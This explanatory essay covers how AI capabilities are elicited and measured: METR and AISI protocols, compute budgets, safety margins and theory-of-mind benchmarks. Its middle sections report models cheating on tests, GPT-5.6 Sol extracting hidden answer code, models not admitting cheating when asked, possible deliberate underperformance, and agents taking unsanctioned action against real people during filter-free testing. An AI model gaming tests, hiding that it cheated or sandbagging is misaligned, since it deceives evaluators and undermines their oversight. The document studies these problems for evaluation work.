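An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is, one added instruction may help. A model that sometimes underestimates the difficulty and sometimes overestimates it is probably bad at judging difficulty, which METR would call a real failure.

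Evaluators keep making repairs during development until they have dealt with all spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important ones.

Sorting failures into real and spurious ones can bias the result in either direction. METR warns that evaluators will overrate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Counting refusals as successes is especially risky, because a model that refuses to write a computer virus may also be unable to write one. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task gives better evidence. A developer who wants a low score could bias the result downward, so METR regards it as a sign of manipulation if excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total. It also proposes that an outside reviewer read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure has an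 acceptable explanation.

METR's categories seem sensible, but when METR published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures divide into these kinds. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Testing without refusals

To find out whether a model that refuses a task could do it, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. The international guide tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can test abilities that an ordinary customer couldn't easily reach.

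This kind of testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI had turned off the developers' filters and given the models internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators therefore have to weigh the realism of a test against the harm it could do, and they need stronger containment than ordinary benchmarks require.

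### More attempts and more computation

Evaluators next decide how many attempts to allow and how much compute the model can use on each. They often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This measure suits a threat where one success is enough and the attacker can easily recognise it. If an attacker gets only one chance, the average success rate is more informative.

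METR's protocol gives each attempt a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. Many evaluations set a much tighter limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They warn that a low score with one restrictive budget may reflect the test's settings rather than the model's ability. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by as much as 25 percent and that newer models benefited more, so keeping the same limit may hide more of what newer models can do.

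In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a single score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure should account for spending if the score keeps rising. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown goes further and proposes that evaluators publish a curve of performance against computation. Readers could then see how a model would perform with an attacker's budget, and whether the curve was still rising when the tests ended.

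### Adding a safety margin

Evaluators who have done all this will still have missed something, so METR adjusts the measured score upwards before comparing it with a danger threshold. Its 2024 protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's success rates at all the levels gives a total, *L*, which converts to a length of task in minutes:

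horizon = 4ᴸ

Here are invented results for a model that fails every task longer than four hours:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | *L* | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 100% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 2.3 | 24 minutes |
| After repairs | 100% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 2.7 | 42 minutes |
| With a margin of 0.3 | | | | | 3.0 | 64 minutes |

METR thought in 2024 that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe by acting autonomously. The invented model's horizon is below one hour after repairs but above it once the margin is added, so the developer would have to treat the model as potentially dangerous.

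Choosing the margin is the hard part. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would. That range is wide, and it covers only the improvements researchers found. The margin also has to allow for chance. If a developer's argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold, METR would have the developer repeat the tests until the confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for choosing when to stop, or else treat the model as above it.

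### The EU code and developers' disclosures

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets rules for elicitation in Appendix 3.2. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, summarises them. Developers who sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples of such methods are fine-tuning and changing the amount of computation, the tools or the prompts.

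A developer can choose not to sign the Code of Practice and instead show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against model developers since 2 August 2026.

Asking for state-of-the-art methods prevents a developer from repeating an old procedure as methods improve, but makes it harder for an outsider to say when a developer has done too little. Matching the potential misuser also means that a model has no single upper limit, because malicious actors differ, as AISI notes, in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A model might be of little use to an amateur but very useful to a well-funded team that can build software around it.

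In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its tests of cyber abilities. It also reported some results from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which the model had five attempts.

A more recent example involving OpenAI is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it, among other things, the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably with fewer safeguards), access to the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software. METR was an outside tester, whereas the details from Anthropic concern the company's own tests.

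These details don't include how long people spent improving the prompts and software, or how many approaches they tried and dropped. Readers need this information to judge whether another team could easily do better. The international guide recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. Publishing those records would make developers' efforts much easier to compare.

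### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can elicit a model's best performance and still not know how to score it. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, now defined as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some runs the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method that the task didn't allow, which METR calls cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same simple software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those runs:

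| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How evaluators count cheating can change whether a task falls within a model's measured limit. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing honestly three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore within the model's 50% horizon unless cheating counts as failure.

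Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it would never have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as in the other runs. In METR's tests, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

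METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

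AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect the rate, so clearer rules might leave fewer runs in dispute. A model might also underperform deliberately, and ordinary elicitation may not reveal it.

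### When to stop searching

No search can prove that the evaluators missed nothing. METR acknowledges that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might produce a large improvement within a week. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

Searching also takes a lot of money and compute. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run. If every run used its full allowance, the evaluation would take almost 27 billion tokens, and repeating it with a second prompt could double that.

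METR asks evaluators to claim only that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, not that no improvement is possible. Another team can test that claim by trying to get a higher score. Evaluators can also run their whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose real ability they know, and see how much of that ability they recover.

Cheaper tests are sometimes enough. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs with a limit of one million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. But it also found that new models solve new tasks in ways that are hard to predict, so a cheap test is safer for ranking models than for ruling out an ability. AISI has released optstop, a tool that it says continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money on measuring a chosen setup, but it can't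 find a better prompt that nobody has tried.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. It also argues that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. A developer that couldn't justify them would need a different argument for safety, such as that its safeguards would still work if the model were more capable than the tests suggested.

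Evaluators can also retest a model after its release. AISI recommends this when a developer adds tools or allows longer inputs, and when outsiders find new ways to bring out abilities. Retesting is most useful while the developer can still restrict the model. If people have already downloaded the model, a worrying result can warn others, but the developer can't take those copies back.

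## Telling an uncovered ability from one the test supplies

When a new prompt, a practice question or a round of training raises a score, it may have removed an obstacle to showing an ability, or it may have supplied part of the ability the test was meant to measure. Researchers need evidence beyond the score to tell the two apart.

### Five checks on an easier test

A better score on an easier test is good evidence that the competence was there all along if it passes these checks:

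1. The help carries no information about the answer. Letting a child point instead of speaking gives nothing away. Reminding the child that Sally didn't see the marble move does, because working that out is part of the task.
2. The test-taker also passes a matched item with the opposite answer. A child who says the number of counters is the same after someone spreads them out should say it has changed after someone takes one away.
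3. Performance varies with the demand as predicted. If forgetting causes the failures, scores should fall again when the tester makes the story longer, and help with something other than memory should make little difference.
4. Success carries over to new material. Someone who has only learned to copy a worked example will fail when the topic changes.
5. An independent measure of the demand predicts who fails. If weak memory is the obstacle, a separate memory test should pick out the children who fail the demanding version, and it should matter less in the easier one.

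In the accidental-change version of Piaget's number task, the naughty teddy's interference provides no clue to the answer. But Moore and Frye found that children did worse when the accident really changed the number, so some correct answers on this version don't show an understanding of number.

Setoh and colleagues gave toddlers practice questions that contained no information about Emma's belief, and scores mostly varied with the practice as predicted. In a matched story, Ethan would move the apple to the other container before taking it away, so a toddler who pointed to the last container that held it would be wrong.

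A few-shot prompt, which shows a model a few solved examples before the question, can reveal the rule for solving the question as well as the format of the answer. An improvement is better evidence that the model already had the ability if it also appears when the examples come from a different topic.

Improvement after fine-tuning is better evidence that a model already had an ability if the training supplied no correct answers. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained models on labels the models had generated themselves. The evidence is also better if the model improves at a skill that the training left out.

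### How much a failure or a pass should change an estimate

Suppose that, before a test, a child or a model is as likely to have an ability as not, and that 95% of those without it fail. If the test is so demanding that 65% of those with the ability also fail, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who failed is competent:

0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.95) ≈ 41%

The failure lowers the estimate only from 50% to 41%. If just 10% of competent subjects fail, the chance of competence after a failure is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence of incompetence when the test makes few other demands.

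Changing a test to help competent subjects pass often helps others pass too. If the new version has two options, for example, about half of those without the ability will pass by guessing.

| Test | Competent who pass | Others who pass | Chance of competence after a failure | Chance of competence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 35% | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| Less demanding, just as hard to pass by luck | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
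| Less demanding and lenient | 90% | 50% | 17% | 64% |

People with the ability are seven times as likely to pass the demanding test as people without it (35% against 5%). If 90% of people with the ability pass an easier test, a pass on the easier test is stronger evidence of the ability than a pass on the demanding one only if fewer than about 13% of people without the ability pass it.

Claims of hidden competence usually concern someone who fails a demanding test but passes an easier one. If luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, the two results give a 92% chance of competence when the easier test is hard to pass by luck. When it is easy to pass by luck, the chance is 55%, barely higher than before any testing. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so a sceptic who began at 10% would end at 58% in the first case and 12% in the second.

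### Right about beliefs, wrong about behaviour

A model can also pass a question-answer test and then fail to use the knowledge the test was supposed to show. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to help write 1,147 two-sentence stories with questions, and had people check them. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after the model is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time.

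| Model | Does Mary know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A tester who asked only the first question would conclude that all these models understand what Mary knows. Their answers to the other two questions suggest that most of them often fail to use that understanding.

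The first question may also be too easy. As in the faux pas stories, the right answer is always no, so a model that leans towards "no" will score well. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the test, scored about 30 points higher on this question than the larger Llama 3.2 3B, which would be odd if the scores reflected understanding. Adding stories in which the character does know would show how much this bias raises scores.

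Many of the scores on the other two questions are well below 50%, too low to be explained by guessing. The models often seem to answer as if the characters know what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it wrote about how dangerous the snake was and gave the same answer. The question about whether Mary's choice was reasonable is also ambiguous. Some models may have judged whether paying for mouldy crisps is a good idea, rather than whether her choice made sense when she had no way of knowing about the mould.

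Gu and colleagues then put the first question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt before asking the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o rose from 50% to 83% on behaviour, but only from 15% to 42% on judgement. The reminder adds no outside information about Mary, because it repeats the model's own answer. But it indicates that what Mary knows is relevant to the later questions, and recognising this unprompted is much of what the test was meant to measure. The improvement shows that the models can use their answer about Mary when reminded of it, but not that they would do so without the reminder in a conversation.

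In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried several kinds of help on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.4% of the time about what characters knew and 28.9% of the time about what they would do. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. Adding a few steps of fine-tuning on answered questions raised it to 69.7%, so most of the gain came from the reminder.

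Adding answered examples to the prompt, without any training, raised the same model's score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both questions depend on the same fact about the character. If the examples had only helped the model to use that fact, both scores should have risen, so the examples probably also pushed the model towards particular answers.

The evidence of carry-over is better for GPT-oss 20B, whose score on judgement rose from 3.1% to 42.2% when it was given examples from other kinds of scenario. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

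Saxena and colleagues tested whether training on right answers supplies something new by comparing it with training on the stories alone. On a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs, models trained with answers outscored those trained on stories alone by 13 points for Llama and 16 for GPT-oss, and the stories alone brought no improvement. The answers therefore mattered, and the researchers rightly say that this comparison can't establish that the models already had the knowledge.

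The gap between knowing something and using it also depends on the test. It was 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but at most 8.5 points on another benchmark, OpenToM, where one model did slightly better on the applied questions. The newest model in the SimpleToM results is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the three models Saxena's team tested are also from 2025 or earlier. These figures are therefore evidence about what a question can miss, not about how today's leading models would perform.

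### Definitions and their use

Teachers often ask students to define a concept to find out whether they understand it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't work for models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to recognise examples, produce new examples, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

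GPT-4o once explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

They start from the premise that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and each misunderstanding leads to predictable mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every one they write. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore rule out every common misunderstanding.

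An interpretation *f* of a concept sorts every possible example into right and wrong, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on everything in *S* must be *f*\*. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways people never do, it may agree with *f*\* on all of *S* and still be wrong elsewhere.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often. The omission is serious because without a human score nobody can tell how unusual the models' mistakes are. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to a similar worry only with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make.

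The critic also complains in the post that the published error rates look worse than they are, because the researchers doubled them so that guessing would count as 1. But the critic halves all three rates, while Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the recognition rate, published as 0.55. The other two should stay at 40%. The critic still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

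One correct definition is weak evidence that a model understands a concept, so the researchers also tried requiring several correct uses of it. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. But getting all ten right is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would do it only about 35% of the time.

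Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked them to classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so 2% of the time or less. Much of this inconsistency may therefore disappear when a model can reason before it answers.

Reasoning helped much less when models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers. A third of o3-mini's marks differed from what they should have been. In a similar case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer as incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every such disagreement as a misunderstanding, since either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But someone who knows what a cousin is can produce the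 same disagreement by miscounting generations.

*CORE* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which models that fail a mathematics exercise can usually still recite the definition of the concept it tests. Hearing the recital would lead a tester to overrate these models, but the exercise alone would not show that they know the definition.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has falsified a definition. Every model missed the same 69 falsified definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model used its own knowledge to fill in what the definition lacked, then approved the result. Such a model may understand the term well and fail because it uses that knowledge to read the definition too charitably.

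### Questions the model has seen before

A model may pass because the test questions and their answers were in its training data. Suppose it has memorised a share *m* of the questions and can solve a share *a* of the rest. Its score will be

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

If a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test's questions and can solve half of the others, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. On new questions of the same difficulty, it would score 50%.

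The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the set, so its correct answers on those pairs are weak evidence that it can work out causes.

A model can also learn a shortcut that happens to suit the test. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It often answered yes just because the sentences shared many words. That shortcut works for many ordinary pairs, but not for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". BERT did much worse on examples the researchers wrote to make such shortcuts fail.

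Changing familiar questions slightly can expose memorised answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave eleven leading models well-known logic puzzles and slightly altered versions. The models tended to do well on the originals, but rarely adjusted their reasoning to the changes. A high score on the familiar versions overstates how well they handle new puzzles. But failing an altered version doesn't prove that a model can't reason about it, because a memorised answer can override a sound method it has also learned. Comparing these failures with performance on entirely new puzzles of the same difficulty would help to show whether the model lacks the method or memorised answers are overriding it.

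### Novices in a laboratory

Some tests measure how much a model helps people, which is different from what the model can do. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, so there is no sign that the models helped novices finish. But so few people finished in either group that completion rates could miss help that got someone only part of the way.

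A low completion rate doesn't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, because a novice might not know what to ask, fail to recognise a good answer, or follow correct instructions clumsily. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what someone can do with it, and either can exceed the other. For example, an inexperienced programmer might be able to write malicious software with a model that couldn't produce it alone. For someone worried about what novices could do with a model, the trial is more relevant than a written biology exam, but it doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained scientist.

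### What it means to have an ability

Some psychologists reject the assumption behind the argument so far, that an ability exists whether or not a particular test reveals it. Simmering and Perone (2013), in *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process*, surveyed nearly 200 tasks and conditions from 50 papers on children's working memory. In almost every study, older children could hold more items. But estimates for seven-year-olds ranged from 1.2 to 5.4 items on simple verbal tasks and from 2.1 to 8.1 on simple visual ones.

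Simmering and Perone think a child's working-memory capacity arises from the child and the task together, so these tasks don't give better or worse readings of one underlying number. They compare capacity to friction, which neither a ball nor a ramp has by itself, but which appears when the ball rolls down the ramp. They reject the distinction between competence and performance because they think nobody can measure competence, so nobody could disprove a claim about it.

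Part of their evidence comes from a computer model of infant memory. In the original experiment, infants saw two displays of blinking coloured squares. On one, a square changed colour with each blink. If infants looked longer at the changing display when each had three squares, researchers concluded that they could remember three squares. But the model produced the same preference even when it hadn't stored every square, so this method can overestimate how much an infant remembers.

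The survey is a strong argument against describing a child's memory with one number, but a weaker one against the idea of competence in general. An engineer who knows a material's friction on several surfaces can often predict its friction on another, even though friction depends on both surfaces. Similarly, a claim that a child understands number can predict results on several different tasks. The claim is testable because the five checks list results that would count against it.

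*Competence and performance revised* (*Synthese*, 2025) keeps the distinction between competence and performance but argues that psychologists sometimes draw it in the wrong place, because they tend to treat a demand that lowers a child's score as irrelevant to a theory of the child's competence. The article calls a demand synchronic if it affects only what the child can show at the time of the test, and diachronic if it also affects how the competence develops.

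Its main example is working out what a speaker means. A child who misunderstands why an adult is asking about Sally may fail a test they would otherwise pass. But the same difficulty in everyday conversation could change what the child learns about other people's minds, and so what the child understands a year later. Rewording the test question would prevent the misunderstanding during the test, but not the effect on learning.

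This makes it harder to explain failures with an independent measure, as it did with self-control. If trouble working out what speakers mean only hides some children's understanding, a test without conversation should remove the difference between these children and others. If the trouble also slowed the development of that understanding, some of the difference should remain.

Harding and Sharadin try to define capability in a way that evaluators of AI models can use. In their view, a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They don't claim that models have intentions.

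Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with addition. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and the user asks for 23 + 34. The model writes 57, which is correct, but it would also write 57 if the user changed 23 to 24. A model that is adding should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording does. An evaluator following their procedure discards answers that fail this test, then checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest, though the evidence is weak if few answers remain.

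Requiring reliability excludes a program that picks tokens at random, even if it sometimes gets an answer right. Allowing any suitable conditions means a bad prompt doesn't count against a model that succeeds with a better one.

Deciding which conditions are suitable is difficult. Harding and Sharadin allow any method of turning a question into a prompt, which could include one that works out the answer and adds it as a hint. The model's answer would then change with the numbers in the question even if the model only copied the hint. To detect this, an evaluator would have to change the question and the hint separately and see which one the model's answer follows.

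Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so strictly speaking it produces another model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original's abilities. They also suggest that when the software around a model is especially complex, the two together may count as a new system. By that standard, the system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi has an ability that the small model inside it may lack.

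Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that changing the input can't distinguish two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in every situation. Researchers may then have to examine the model's internal workings. But Millière and Rathkopf warn against concluding that a model lacks an ability because it works differently from a person, a mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism.

Millière and Rathkopf also use addition as their example. A huge table of memorised sums doesn't make a model competent, because it is no help with a sum that isn't in the table. A model that has learned a general method is competent even if no person adds that way. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the ones we know best, but they think the comparison with humans should guide what researchers look for without setting the requirements for competence. If the definition of an ability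 included the way human brains carry it out, no experiment could show that a computer had it.

This is compatible with the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. A model can have a general method that no person uses, and a short exam can still be a poor way to detect it, because the questions rule out only human misunderstandings. An evaluator who can't assume that a model's mistakes will be like a person's has to test the ability on a much wider range of material.
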